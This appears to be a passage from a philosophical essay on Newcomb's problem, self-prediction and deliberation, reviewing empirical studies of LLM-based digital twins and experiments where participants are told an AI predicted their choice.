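The betting argument succeeds for anyone who defines probability by bets. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, show that Frank Ramsey's theory, which treats a degree of belief as a disposition to accept certain gambles, does not allow a probability for the act one is now choosing. Critics of the argument therefore need another account of what a probability is. Hájek argues that probabilities mainly measure a person's uncertainty, and a person who is still deliberating is uncertain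 about what she will do.

### Whether the probabilities have any use

Spohn also argued that probabilities for acts have no use in making a decision. The teacher needs to know what each job would lead to and how much she would like the results, but how likely she is to take the job seems irrelevant. Joyce agrees that "I will probably do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning, but he thinks the probabilities help to explain how a decision is made. As the city job looks better to her, she becomes more confident that she will decide on it, and when she is certain, she has decided. Because these beliefs are self-fulfilling, whichever one she adopts will provide its own evidence, so Joyce allows her to ignore her past record while she deliberates.

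Liu and Price think the dispute between Joyce and Levi is mostly about words. Joyce counts an intention that is still forming as a kind of belief, but Ramsey would not. Both deny that the teacher has to settle the question from the evidence a bystander would use.

Whether you can assign probabilities to your own choices affects whether you can use causal decision theory in some problems. You don't need these probabilities in Newcomb's problem, because taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds. But in Death in Damascus, the traveller's opinion about where Death is waiting depends on how likely he thinks he is to go to each city. If he may not assign that probability, he can't use the causal rule to decide where to go. Levi accepts this and considers it an objection to causal decision theory.

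Hájek adds that the gaps would spread. If a man is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he picks Iraq, he can have no probability for her worrying either. Liu and Price (2019) reply in *Heart of DARCness* that such gaps are common. Their example is Miss Marple, who is 75% sure before lunch that the butler did it, learns something new at lunch, and has no probability for his guilt while she thinks it over in the garden that afternoon. This makes the gaps less alarming, but it doesn't show that deliberation must produce one. While still deliberating, Miss Marple may well think that the butler looks guiltier than he did that morning. Similarly, in another of Hájek's examples, someone is weighing offers from two universities when one of them adds $10,000 to the salary. She would naturally think herself likelier to accept that offer, even before she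 has decided.

### Whether a choice is evidence about the past

Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem. He takes the predictor's reliability to mean that most people do what it predicted. Suppose this is true of 90% of the people it expects to take one box and 90% of those it expects to take both, and that the chooser thinks there is a 1% chance that it expected her to take one. By Bayes' rule, her probability for the million if she takes one box is

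(0.9 × 0.01) ÷ (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 0.009 ÷ 0.108 = 8.3%

The 0.108 is her probability of taking one box, and Levi says she should not have a probability for that. Neal, answering an earlier paper by Levi, thinks it more natural to state how often the predictor is right about people who make each choice. The chooser then starts with a 90% probability of getting the million given that she takes one box, and needs no probability for her own act. Ramsey also thought that a person could have a degree of belief in a result, given an act, without having a degree of belief about whether they will do the act.

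Ramsey's own thesis is a more serious threat to the evidential argument for one-boxing. He wrote in 1929 that what a person is now choosing is, for her, "irrelevant to any past event". While she is choosing, it is in her power to make it true or false that she will do it, so she can't treat this as a fact to discover. Other people can treat her choice as a sign of the past, and so can she later. Huw Price developed this in 1993 into the view that agents treat their free actions as probabilistically independent of everything except their effects.

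In Newcomb's problem, this would make the million equally probable whichever act she considers. Evidential decision theory would then recommend taking both boxes, as causal decision theory does. Eells reached the same result, but only for a chooser who knew her own beliefs and desires almost perfectly, which Ramsey's thesis does not require.

Much depends on what counts as an effect. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, recommends taking one box in the most supernatural versions of Newcomb's problem and both boxes in realistic ones. Price suggests describing the supernatural versions as cases in which causation is strange, rather than cases in which a choice is evidence of an outcome it doesn't cause. Price expects experts to suspect a verbal trick, and a two-boxer will want to know how renaming the connection could make it sensible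 to give up $1,000.

Arif Ahmed is among those who reject the claim that deliberation crowds out prediction, and his defence of evidential theory gives him reason to resist Ramsey's thesis too. He answered Pollock's genetic test by arguing that, before the test, the chooser's choice is still a sign to her of what is in the box, but if Ramsey is right, it is never a sign to her. Hájek objects that choosers plainly do have evidence about what they will do. They know how they have chosen before and how similar people choose, and they can feel their own inclinations, which onlookers cannot.

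Ramsey lets the chooser treat her act as evidence once she has acted, which makes his position awkward. Just after taking one box, she can be 90% confident of finding the million. She knows this beforehand, so it is hard to see why she should give any other figure when she asks what she will find if she takes one box. Someone could still insist that she shouldn't ask this while deliberating, but that wouldn't show that her act is no evidence.

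Two-boxers don't need Ramsey's thesis. In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow (2021) describes someone choosing between two boxes that hold the same amount, $100 each if a reliable predictor expected her to take the left one and $10 each if it expected her to take the right one. If she finds herself reaching for the left box, that is strong evidence that each box holds $100. But because both boxes hold the same amount, causal decision theory gives her no more reason to take one than the other. Gallow explains the left box's appeal as an illusion. As she wavers, her confidence that the boxes hold $100 each rises and falls with her inclination to take the left one, and this can feel like control over the money.

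### Making up one's mind and finding out

Ramsey may have been wrong about evidence, but he was right that people don't usually learn what they are about to do by studying themselves. Philosophers have noticed the same thing about belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) quotes Gareth Evans, who observed that when someone is asked whether she thinks there will be a third world war, she considers the world and not her own mind. Philosophers call this transparency, because she looks through the question about her belief to the question about the world.

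Richard Moran extended the idea to action in 2001. He distinguished a theoretical question, which a person answers by describing her state of mind, from a deliberative one, which she answers by making up her mind. In the experiments on stockings and switched photographs, people mostly answered theoretical questions, since they had to say what had influenced them. Someone who asks herself what she is going to do normally considers what she has most reason to do, and knows the answer because she has decided.

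Liu and Price illustrate the difference with a guest house. On the first morning, the owner asks a guest whether he wants toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. If he says yes to toast today, he has ordered it, and she can charge him even if he doesn't eat it. His answer about tomorrow is only a forecast, so she can't charge him if it turns out wrong. After a week of bad forecasts, she sarcastically asks whether he wants toast today and whether he expects to order it today. Liu and Price think the second question now merely repeats the first, and that this is what is right about Levi's slogan.

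They consider a guest whose phone has tracked his habits and can forecast his order while he is still deciding. They think the phone isn't part of the agent, because it shares no responsibility for the decision. Even if they are right, the guest can read the forecast. If it gives an 80% chance of toast and the phone is usually right, he seems to have good reason to believe it before he has decided.

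People can also learn about their attitudes in ways other than making up their minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kate, who believes her therapist when he tells her that she resents her mother. He is wrong, but he could have been right, and Kate would then have learned something about herself that thinking about her mother's conduct might never have revealed.

### A smoker who has failed before

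Suppose a man resolves to give up smoking. He has made the same resolution ten times and kept it for more than a month only twice. If someone asks whether he is going to quit, he can answer by deciding, and say yes. But if he answers as an observer would, he should say he probably won't manage it.

The puzzle is what he should believe. In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova considers a similar case, taken from the philosopher Berislav Marušić, of someone who wants to run a marathon but has kept only 30% of her past exercise resolutions. If she believes she will stick to her training, she goes against the evidence. If she believes she probably won't, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to do it. Vavova compares her with a runner who is sure to keep training but has a 30% chance of winning a place in the race by lottery. The odds are the same, but sticking to the training is up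 to the runner and winning the lottery is not. Vavova thinks the first runner makes a mistake if she treats the two alike when deciding what to do.

Vavova's position is between Levi's and Hájek's. She keeps the probabilities that Levi would remove, but denies that they should affect a bookmaker and someone deliberating in the same way. They still matter to the person deliberating, because a smoker who ignores how hard quitting is may try to quit at a stressful time with no one to help him. White (2020), in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, similarly argues that imperfect people have a responsibility to manage themselves by taking account of how they are likely to go wrong.

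It is less clear how the probabilities should differ. Vavova suggests that the runner might be more confident of success than her record warrants because the outcome is up to her, or might treat the record as weaker evidence. But the runner's earlier resolutions were also up to her, and she broke 70% of them. Unless something has changed, such as her finding a training partner, her freedom seems no reason to expect a better result this time.

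The smoker's case is less of a problem for Ramsey than it looks, because quitting takes hundreds of choices, most of them in the future. Ramsey allowed that a person can ask "Shall I be able to keep it up?" as a question of fact, though he thought this meant standing apart from one's future self. Joyce also lets a person ignore evidence only about the choice at hand. The smoker can therefore decide today to throw away his cigarettes and still predict that he will buy more on Saturday.

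His resolution may also be sincere and show what he values. If he thinks his health matters more than smoking and would be glad of anything that helped him stop, his relapses may show weakness rather than a hidden preference for cigarettes. But if he never threw a packet away or turned one down, it would be hard to keep believing him, because a person who makes up his mind about what matters has to let the answer guide some of what he does. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, proposes looking first at happier cases, in which people predict that they will do what they have strong reason to do. The decision and the forecast agree in those cases, so nobody has to ask which of them a person's word expresses.

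### Whether the choice was already there

On a different view, a person who thinks she is making up her mind is really uncovering a decision she had in effect already made. Neal reports that Spohn took this view of Newcomb's problem in 2011. Even if the chooser first considers the question after the boxes are ready, her thinking only reveals an opinion already latent in her. Viger and his colleagues argued similarly in 2019 that the final choice results from a process that began before the prediction. If so, the decision could have influenced the prediction, and Spohn concluded that causal decision theorists should take one box.

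Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a different conclusion. His version of the problem gives the chooser ample time, with pencil and paper, after the predictor has filled the box or left it empty. In 2013 Peter Slezak suggested that a predictor could use brain recordings that show a decision about 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of it. Neal calls it ridiculous to allow less than half a second for the choice. In 1977 the philosopher J. L. Mackie thought it was pointless to ask what a person should do if her earlier character rigidly determined her choice, but he took a softer view of cases where the predictor is sometimes wrong.

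Spohn could answer that a change of mind may be predictable. Some people are disposed to take one box until they hear a good argument for taking both, and a predictor who knew this, and knew which arguments they would think of, could forecast the change. But a disposition to be persuaded is not yet a decision, and if the argument occurs to someone only because of a chance memory while she is deliberating, nothing in her earlier state settled her choice. Even if her disposition did settle it, a two-boxer can say that she controls only what she does now, and that taking one box now will not change the disposition she had yesterday.

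### What a predicted chooser can know about her values

In Newcomb's problem everyone wants only money, so predicting a choice means predicting only which act the chooser will think rational. Predicting which job the teacher will choose is partly predicting what she cares about. Suppose her sister, who is usually right about her, has already guessed which job she will take and, if the guess was the job in the village, has rented her a cottage there. The teacher is still undecided but notices that she is leaning towards the village.

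On Hájek's view, this makes it more likely that the cottage is there. Knowing her values can include knowing what she will probably choose, and her leanings are evidence of that for her as much as for her sister. On Levi's view, she can know how she ranks the two lives and what each job would bring, but she can't use this to assign a probability to going. On Ramsey's view, she can infer that the cottage is there only once she has decided.

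On Moran's account, the teacher knows that she puts her parents first because she has considered the matter and concluded that they should come first. Her sister may have predicted this, but could not have known it in that way. If Spohn's later view is right, however, the teacher is only now finding out what her sister had already seen. The research on constructed preferences suggests that her sister could also have guessed correctly even if the teacher had no settled ranking, by knowing how she tends to make up her mind. The teacher's decision doesn't settle whether she will still put her parents first after two winters in the village, and her sister may be the better judge of that.

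## How predictable people are, and how they choose when told they were predicted

The teacher's sister, who has known her all her life, is usually right about her, while Newcomb's predictor is right about nearly everyone. Researchers have recently measured how close a well-informed predictor of real people can come to that accuracy, mostly by using digital twins. A digital twin is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, that is given data about one person and asked to answer new questions as that person would. Psychologists have also shown people two boxes and told them that a computer had already predicted what they would take.

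### Comparing a predictor with people's own second answers

Suppose a shopper says in February that she would pay $6 for a bottle of shampoo, and in March that she would not. A predictor who makes the same forecast both times must be wrong once, however well he knows her. So it makes sense to compare a predictor's accuracy with how closely people match their own earlier answers.

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Database Report*, describe Twin-2K-500, a data set that makes this comparison possible. In early 2025, 2,058 Americans answered about 500 questions in three weekly rounds, covering their personality, reasoning, attitudes to money and many other topics. Two weeks after the third round began, they answered 88 of the questions again. These came from 16 well-known experiments on judgement, including a version of Allais's gambles, and from a list of 40 products that people could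 buy or refuse at a stated price. The researchers then used each person's other answers to build a twin of that person, and gave it the same 88 questions.

They scored each answer by how close it came to the person's first one. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person said 5 has missed by a sixth of the range and scores 83.3%. The averages were:

| | Average score |
|---|---|
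| People's own second answers | 81.7% |
| Digital twins | 71.7% |
| Random answers | 59.2% |

The twins scored 88% as high as the people themselves, but random answers scored 72% as high. The twins therefore covered a little over half of the distance between the random score and people's own consistency.

### Scoring well without telling people apart

Even that comparison flatters a predictor who knows only what people are generally like. Suppose three people rate how important it is to live near their parents, on a scale from 1 to 7, and two predictors guess their ratings:

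| | First person | Second person | Third person | Average score | Correlation with the real ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real ratings | 4 | 5 | 6 | | |
| Same guess for everyone | 5 | 5 | 5 | 88.9% | 0 |
| Right order, but too low | 2 | 3 | 4 | 66.7% | 1 |

Strictly, the correlation is undefined for a constant guess, but researchers count it as 0. The first predictor has the better score even though it doesn't show who cares more about living near family, while the second gets every rating wrong but gets the differences between the three people exactly right.

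Digital twins turn out to be more like the first predictor. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which the journal *Science Advances* published in 2026, the researchers invited people from Twin-2K-500 back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 of them took part. The studies had 164 outcomes, such as how willing people were to share a news article or apply for a particular job. Peng and his colleagues compared twins that had all of a person's earlier answers with simpler versions of the same model:

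| What the model had about each person | Average score | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.197 |
| Only 14 facts, such as age, education and party | 74.6% | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 73.4% | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 62.9% | 0.001 |

Giving the model hundreds of a person's answers about their character and habits raised its score by only 0.2 points over giving it 14 demographic facts, a difference that could easily be chance. The answers did help the model tell people apart, but the correlation was still low, at about 0.2. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

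The twins also erred in consistent ways. They varied less than people do and relied on stereotypes. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* describes this as answering as an average woman rather than an individual one. The twins were also more rational than the people they stood for. In Toubia and colleagues' earlier test, about 45% of people but 4% of twins refused a vaccine that was risky but less dangerous than the disease. When offered Allais's gambles, every twin took the safer one, while people were divided and many broke the independence rule.

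These twins used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) repeated the original Twin-2K-500 test with several other models, some more recent. Average scores ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, and most correlations across people were still below 0.30. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar problem with personality questionnaires, where low average error often came from predicting how people usually score.

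### A more favourable result

The best-known evidence in favour of digital twins comes from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. These people also completed the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes to politics, religion, family and institutions, and repeated it two weeks later. The researchers counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the person's answer exactly:

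| | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| People's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Model given only demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Random answers | 35% |

Predicting the same answer for everyone scores at most 59.3%, so a score of 72.8% requires distinguishing between people. The model closed about two-thirds of the gap between 59.3% and people's consistency with their own answers.

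Some of the contrast with Peng's study came from how the correlations were calculated. Peng and colleagues note that they calculated correlations across people for each question, while Park and colleagues had originally calculated them across questions for each person. These two figures can be far apart, as with the three parents who knew the order of their own concerns but not how they compared with one another. The difference in calculation can't explain the exact matches, though. Park's team used a more recent AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, in the current version of their paper, but that probably isn't the main reason either, because a much smaller open model reached 69.0% with the same information.

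The questions probably matter more. A person's views on abortion are a good guide to their views on other contested issues, and Park's model had people's answers to many related questions, although the researchers removed those that overlapped too closely with the ones it had to predict. Peng's questions were new and often unlike anything in the twin's data. Questions about people's circumstances may be even easier to predict. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey that covers topics such as work, family and how people spend their time. Their best versions scored 78.8%, with a correlation across people of 0.59.

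Park's method did not help predict choices that involved real money. People played five economic games, the part of the study closest to the choice that Newcomb's predictor has to forecast. One was a prisoner's dilemma, which Lewis argued is a Newcomb problem. The average error was 0.29 with the interview and survey answers, 0.27 with demographic facts alone, and 0.21 for people's own repeated choices.

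### Lasting answers that other answers do not reveal

In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) tried to measure how much these models miss of what is distinctive about a person. They first checked a predictor that ignores the person and guesses the average of everyone else's answers. It scored 75.6% on the original Twin-2K-500 test, compared with the 72.7% they calculated for the twins. It also beat the models on the three other data sets they examined.

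They then subtracted the average human answer to each question from people's answers and from the model's predictions. This gave how far each person departed from the average and how far the model predicted they would. The squared correlation between the two is the share of the variation in people's departures that the model explains. It was 4.4% in Peng's 19 studies and 5.3% in Twin-2K-500.

Since people in Twin-2K-500 answered some questions twice, Ahn and colleagues could also estimate how much there was to explain. The correlation between people's first and second departures was 0.612. On the same assumptions as the earlier reliability formula, this means that 61.2% of the variation lasted for the four weeks or so between the two answers, and the rest was noise. A predictor who knew the lasting part perfectly would explain 61.2%. A person's own earlier answer contains noise too, so it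 explains less:

0.612² = 0.375, or about 37%

A predictor could therefore do better than repeating someone's earlier answer, but the twins' 5.3% is far below both figures.

Little of the lasting part comes from a general tendency to give higher or lower answers than other people. That tendency accounts for 6.4% of the variation, while departures specific to each question account for 54.8%. A person's earlier answer to the same question recovers 58% of this question-specific part, and the twin recovers 10%. Ahn and colleagues can't tell whether the model lacks the information it needs or fails to use it. A comparison by Peng and colleagues suggests that much of the information may be missing. They trained a conventional statistical program on the same personal data and other people's answers to the question it had to predict. Even with data from 650 people, its average correlation stayed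 below 0.29.

These results suggest that people may have many particular attitudes that last at least a few weeks and are only loosely connected. If everyone constructed their preferences from nothing as they answered, their answers would not differ from the average in the same way a month later, unless they remembered what they had said. And if a few lasting concerns settled most of a person's answers, 500 answers should have revealed more about the rest. The repeated questions came from experiments on judgement and shopping, however, and a person's deepest concerns may be more closely connected than her views about shampoo.

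### Whether this is accurate enough for Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor can score well just by knowing what most people do, but then a person's choice is no evidence about what is in the opaque box. For example, if 60% of people take both boxes and the predictor always forecasts two-boxing, it is right 60% of the time, but the opaque box is always empty. Lewis's test averages the predictor's accuracy on two-boxers (100%) and one-boxers (0%), so this predictor scores 50%.

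What matters is the gap between the probability of the million given one-boxing and its probability given two-boxing, which only has to exceed 0.001 with the usual prizes. If a predictor forecasts one-boxing as often as people choose it, this gap equals the correlation between forecasts and choices. With a correlation of 0.2, one-boxing would be ahead by

0.2 × $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $199,000

So a predictor no better than Peng's twins might be good enough to make the two decision theories disagree. But the twins would have to do as well on Newcomb's problem as on Peng's questions, and, unlike Cassandra's philosophy student, the chooser must not already know what the forecast relies on.

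Brain recordings can supply facts that the chooser doesn't have, but so far only shortly before she acts. In *Realizing Newcomb's Problem* (2013), Slezak thought his proposed experiment, with a window of under half a second, would be easy to carry out. In 2008, Chun Siong Soon, John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues asked people in a scanner to press a left or right button whenever they felt like it. They could predict the button from brain activity with about 60% accuracy, roughly seven seconds before people thought they had decided. That would be accurate enough for Newcomb's problem with its usual prizes. But people had no reason to prefer either button, so the result may not extend to a choice that they think through with pencil and paper.

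### Early experiments with two boxes

In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky gave a version of Newcomb's problem to 40 students who had just played a series of computer games for points. One box held 20 points, and the other held either 250 or nothing. The students read that a program had analysed their earlier choices to predict this one. They also read that 92% of people who had taken only the second box had found the 250 points, compared with 17% of people who had taken both. On those figures, the evidential values are:

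V(one box) = 0.92 × 250 = 230 points

V(both boxes) = 20 + 0.17 × 250 = 62.5 points

Of the 40 students, 65% took one box. With so few people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 80%.

Shafir and Tversky connected this with the students' choices in the earlier games, some of which were prisoner's dilemmas. When students knew that the other player had refused to cooperate, 3% cooperated, compared with 16% when they knew that the other player had cooperated and 37% when they did not know. Many of them must have cooperated without knowing, though they would have refused whatever they found out. Shafir and Tversky suggested that people in such cases act as if they could influence what is already settled, without really believing that they can, and called this "quasi-magical thinking". The percentages also fit a more charitable explanation from evidential decision theory, which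 is that a player's own choice is evidence about the other player's choice only until she learns what it was.

The computer program in that experiment was made up, but Tabatabaeian, Pilkington and Dale (2015), in *Real-world implementation of Newcomb's thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques*, did forecast people's choices. They recorded how people moved a computer mouse while reading the instructions and while deciding, and used the movements to predict each decision before the person made it. They were right 73% of the time. As with the digital twins, how impressive that is depends on how evenly people were divided. If 65% took one box, as in Shafir and Tversky's experiment, always forecasting one-boxing would be right 65% of the time. The researchers also thought the movements revealed people's indecision between the two options, so they may partly have been detecting decisions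 that were already under way.

### Prize money and an AI that predicted nothing

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, four studies with 1,305 people in total. In the main task, one box held $1, and a second, opaque box held $3 if an AI had predicted that the person would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. The researchers did not say how accurate the AI was, and it actually made no predictions. In the first study, they preset the forecast so that everybody was predicted to take only the opaque box. Every opaque box therefore held $3, and people who took it alone earned $1 less than they would have by taking both.

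For comparison, other people faced the same prizes but heard that a random device had decided what the opaque box held. The shares who took one box were:

| | AI predictor | Random device |
|---|---|---|
| First study (200 people) | 41.0% | 26.0% |
| Second study, without any interaction | 45.0% | 15.3% |
| Second study, after interacting with the AI or device | 42.0% | 15.3% |

Across the two studies (801 people), the odds of one-boxing were 3.39 times as high with the AI (95% interval 2.45 to 4.70). Odds are the number of people who take one box divided by the number who take both, so this doesn't mean 3.39 times as many people took one box. The odds ratio was about 2 in the first study and 4.3 in the second, and the second study counts for more in the pooled figure because it had more people.

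In the second study, people who had a short conversation with a chatbot before choosing were no more likely to take one box than people who had told the AI nothing. The chatbot asked about an expensive thing they had bought and how they felt about luck and regret. The researchers had instructed it to make people feel that it understood them and to end by telling them that it knew what they would do next. The two groups also gave similar estimates of the AI's accuracy, averaging 62.9% with the conversation and 62.1% without it. People seem to have trusted the label "AI" without asking what evidence it could have had about them, the question Neal and Hoang consider essential.

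The effect also appeared when the predictor was a human expert. In the third study, 303 people read about everyday versions of the problem. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer someone a job, based on a prediction of whether she will interview elsewhere, and she has to decide whether to accept another interview. People made the choice corresponding to one-boxing in 10.6% of cases without a prediction, 26.7% when an AI had made one and 36.6% when a human expert had. These choices were hypothetical, and some people gave reasons unrelated to prediction, such as not wanting to work for a company that hires this way.

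### Whether the one-boxers were following evidential theory

Naito and Shirado conclude that an AI predictor leads people to treat their own choice as evidence of what the AI has predicted. They don't consider this irrational, since evidential decision theory can recommend one box. But with such similar prizes, the theory requires a much more accurate predictor than usual. By the earlier formula, the threshold is

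1/2 + $1/(2 × $3) = 2/3

The participants' average estimate was about 62%. For someone who believed exactly that about both choices, the evidential values are:

V(one box) = 0.62 × $3 = $1.86

V(both boxes) = $1 + 0.38 × $3 = $2.14

The theory therefore tells the average participant to take both boxes, as causal decision theory does. More than 40% took one.

The average alone doesn't refute Naito and Shirado's reading, because people's beliefs differ. If 45% of participants thought the AI was right 80% of the time and the others thought 47%, the average would still be about 62%, and the first group would be correct to take one box on the evidential rule. In that case, though, one-boxers would have given much higher estimates than two-boxers. In both AI groups of the second study, the two kinds of chooser gave similar estimates, and the differences were not statistically significant. This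 is stronger evidence than the average that most one-boxers did not simply calculate evidential values from their beliefs about accuracy. (One of the two comparisons had a p-value of 0.08, so a modest difference remains possible.)

People's choices may also be consistent with evidential theory because of how the survey question was worded. After choosing, people estimated how often the AI would predict "the same choice you selected" if they played 100 times. A one-boxer therefore estimated its accuracy only for one-boxing, and nobody asked her how accurate it would have been if she had taken both boxes. Suppose she thinks it correctly predicts 62% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers, an average of 71%. She would then expect $1 + 0.2 × $3 = $1.60 from two-boxing, less than the $1.86 she expects from one-boxing. To find out how common such beliefs are, researchers would have to ask each person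 for both figures, preferably before she chose.

Naito and Shirado explain the similar estimates by what they call internal coherence, which is how strongly a person expects to do what she anticipates doing. Someone might think the AI has foreseen the choice she is inclined to make, but feel free to do something else at the last moment. She would then see no connection between her final act and what is in the box, and take both. This resembles Jeffrey's distinction between a decision and the act that follows. But on their formula, even a perfectly coherent person needs to think the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time before she should take one box.

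They also didn't measure coherence in individuals. They fitted a model that mixes causal and evidential reasoning to people's choices, and estimated one figure for everyone who faced the AI (0.68) and another for everyone who faced the random device (0.44). Both figures were so uncertain that the model gave only an 83% probability that the first was higher. The mixed model fitted the choices better than one in which everyone reasoned causally, but only slightly better than one in which everyone reasoned evidentially. Since each person chose only once, the model can't show why one participant took one box and another with the same beliefs took both.

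One-boxers' explanations suggest that they had several different reasons. One wrote that, assuming the AI was highly accurate, committing to the opaque box was the only way to get the most money, which is good evidential reasoning. Others tried to outwit the AI. One had the impression that it would expect her to take the guaranteed dollar, "so I chose the other option". If she was right, the opaque box was empty and she gave up the only dollar on offer, a choice that neither decision theory supports. Between 15% and 26% of people took one box even when a random device had decided what was in it, so some of the one-boxers in the AI groups had probably misunderstood the task or were not trying to get the most money.

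People who took more risks in general, and those who knew more about AI, were more likely to take one box. Beliefs about free will and determinism made no detectable difference. The link with risk is puzzling if people understood the problem, because taking both boxes pays a dollar more however the gamble turns out. It makes more sense if some of them saw a choice between a safe dollar and a chance of three, and forgot that taking both boxes would give them the dollar and the chance.

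### Playing five times

In the fourth study, 201 people faced the same choice five times and saw after each round what the AI had predicted. It always predicted one box for about half of them and both boxes for the rest. One-boxing stayed about the same in the first group but fell in the second, to 30.6% in the last round.

As a result, the AI's overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although its forecasts never changed. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Accuracy was bound to start near 50% because two similar groups faced opposite forecasts. The rise came mainly from the second group. A simple explanation is that the opaque box was empty in every round, so anyone who took it alone earned nothing. People could have learned to take the sure dollar without changing their minds about whether the AI could predict their choices, and their average estimate of its accuracy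 did stay at about 58%.

Naito and Shirado also stress that 30.6% was still twice the 15.3% who took one box in the earlier study with a random device, even after the AI had repeatedly failed. Their participants played five times, but those in the earlier study played only once. Participants had seen at most four results before their last choice, and the AI had been wrong every time only for those who always took one box, since it was right whenever someone took both.

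In the first group, by contrast, the opaque box always held $3. Two-boxers earned $4 and saw that the AI was wrong about them, while one-boxers earned $3 and saw it predict them correctly every time. Someone who took one box in all five rounds could not discover that the $3 would have been there whatever she did, so she had good reason to think that the AI knew her well.

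## Modelling a predicted agent whose values are unsettled

A predictor can forecast a teacher's choice by counting her past answers. Advising her, or judging whether she will keep a promise, also requires a view about why her answers vary. Suppose she must choose between a permanent post at an established school and a better-paid post at a new school, which has an even chance of closing within a year. A friend asks her every Monday which she would take. Over ten weeks she names the permanent post seven times and the new school three times, and nothing she learns in between explains the changes.

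### One set of values and random mistakes

Researchers who build AI systems to learn what people want usually assume that a person has one utility function and sometimes fails to follow it. Tan and colleagues give the standard formula, which machine-learning researchers call Boltzmann rationality and economists call the logit model:

P(option) = e^(β × EU(option)) ÷ (the sum of e^(β × EU) over all the options)

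With two options, this is the formula that Morris and colleagues fitted to people's choices of homes, in which a higher β means fewer mistakes. Let the new school be worth 1 to her if it survives and 0 if it closes, an expected utility of 0.5, and let the permanent post be worth 0.6. If β is 8.5,

P(permanent post) = e^5.1 ÷ (e^5.1 + e^4.25) = 164 ÷ (164 + 70) = 70%

On this model, her values are settled, and only how accurately her answers reflect them varies. The model implies that she should take the permanent post and that her three answers for the new school were mistakes.

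The model predicts too many mistakes in easy choices. Suppose the established school offers two versions of the same post, one with a small bonus that raises its utility from 0.60 to 0.62. With the same β, the teacher would choose the version with the bonus only 54% of the time, though almost everyone would take it. A modeller can fix this by raising β for easy comparisons, but then has to estimate which comparisons are easy. Tan and colleagues object more broadly that many mistakes are not random. People's answers shift in predictable directions when the wording changes or when they have just seen an irrelevant number. If the friend mentioned the higher salary on three of the Mondays, random error is the wrong explanation for the answers on those days.

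### Several utility functions

A modeller can instead give the teacher more than one utility function. In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, Oesterheld (2018) treats utility functions as rival hypotheses about an agent, uses Bayes' theorem to give each a probability, and weights its output by that probability. He thinks the agent is only a physical structure that the functions describe more or less well, so none of them has to be its real utility function.

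The probabilities can mean two things. They might express the modeller's ignorance about a single function that never changes. In that case the teacher should give the same answer every Monday, so ignorance alone can't explain her record. Or the function that guides her might really differ from week to week. Marketing researchers often use models of this kind, called random-utility models, in which a person always takes the best option but her utilities fluctuate. Suppose the teacher is cautious in 70% of weeks and bold in the rest:

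| | Cautious weeks | Bold weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent post | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| New school | 0.50 | 0.50 |

She now makes no mistakes, because each answer fits her utilities at the time. If she weights the two functions by how often she has them, the permanent post is worth 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.595, and she should take it. But this comparison needs a common scale, like the one Pettigrew needs to compare a person's present and future selves. If the bold function ran from 0 to 4 instead of from 0 to 1, the new school would be worth 0.95 and the permanent post 0.91.

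A modeller who distrusts these weights can keep both functions and drop the probabilities. This is the representation of incomplete preferences described earlier, so the agent has no ranking of the two posts and may take either. The model predicts that she will take the bonus, because it is better on both functions, but not how often she will choose the permanent post. The seven Mondays out of ten may then depend on something other than her values, such as how she slept.

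### A part that forecasts and a part that acts

Hoang divides a person into two parts, Emma, who forms beliefs by Bayes' rule, and Dan, who makes the decision. Emma may judge that the permanent post is better and still think there is a 30% chance that Dan will take the new school. The model doesn't explain why Dan's choices vary. He might make random mistakes, have changing utilities or follow a rule that doesn't use utilities.

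Emma must never be certain of what Dan will do. If she gave the new school a probability of zero, she could not calculate what to expect given that Dan takes it, because that would mean dividing by zero. Hoang thinks some doubt is reasonable anyway, since Dan could change slightly in the seconds before he decides.

Emma recommends whichever option she expects to be best but doesn't assume that Dan will follow her advice, which makes the model useful for planning. If Emma expects Dan to waver, she can suggest that the teacher sign the contract for the permanent post on a Monday when she favours it. Signing early would have a different justification in the other models. It prevents a mistake in the random-error model, but lets the cautious teacher overrule the bold one in the changing-utilities model.

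### What data could tell the models apart

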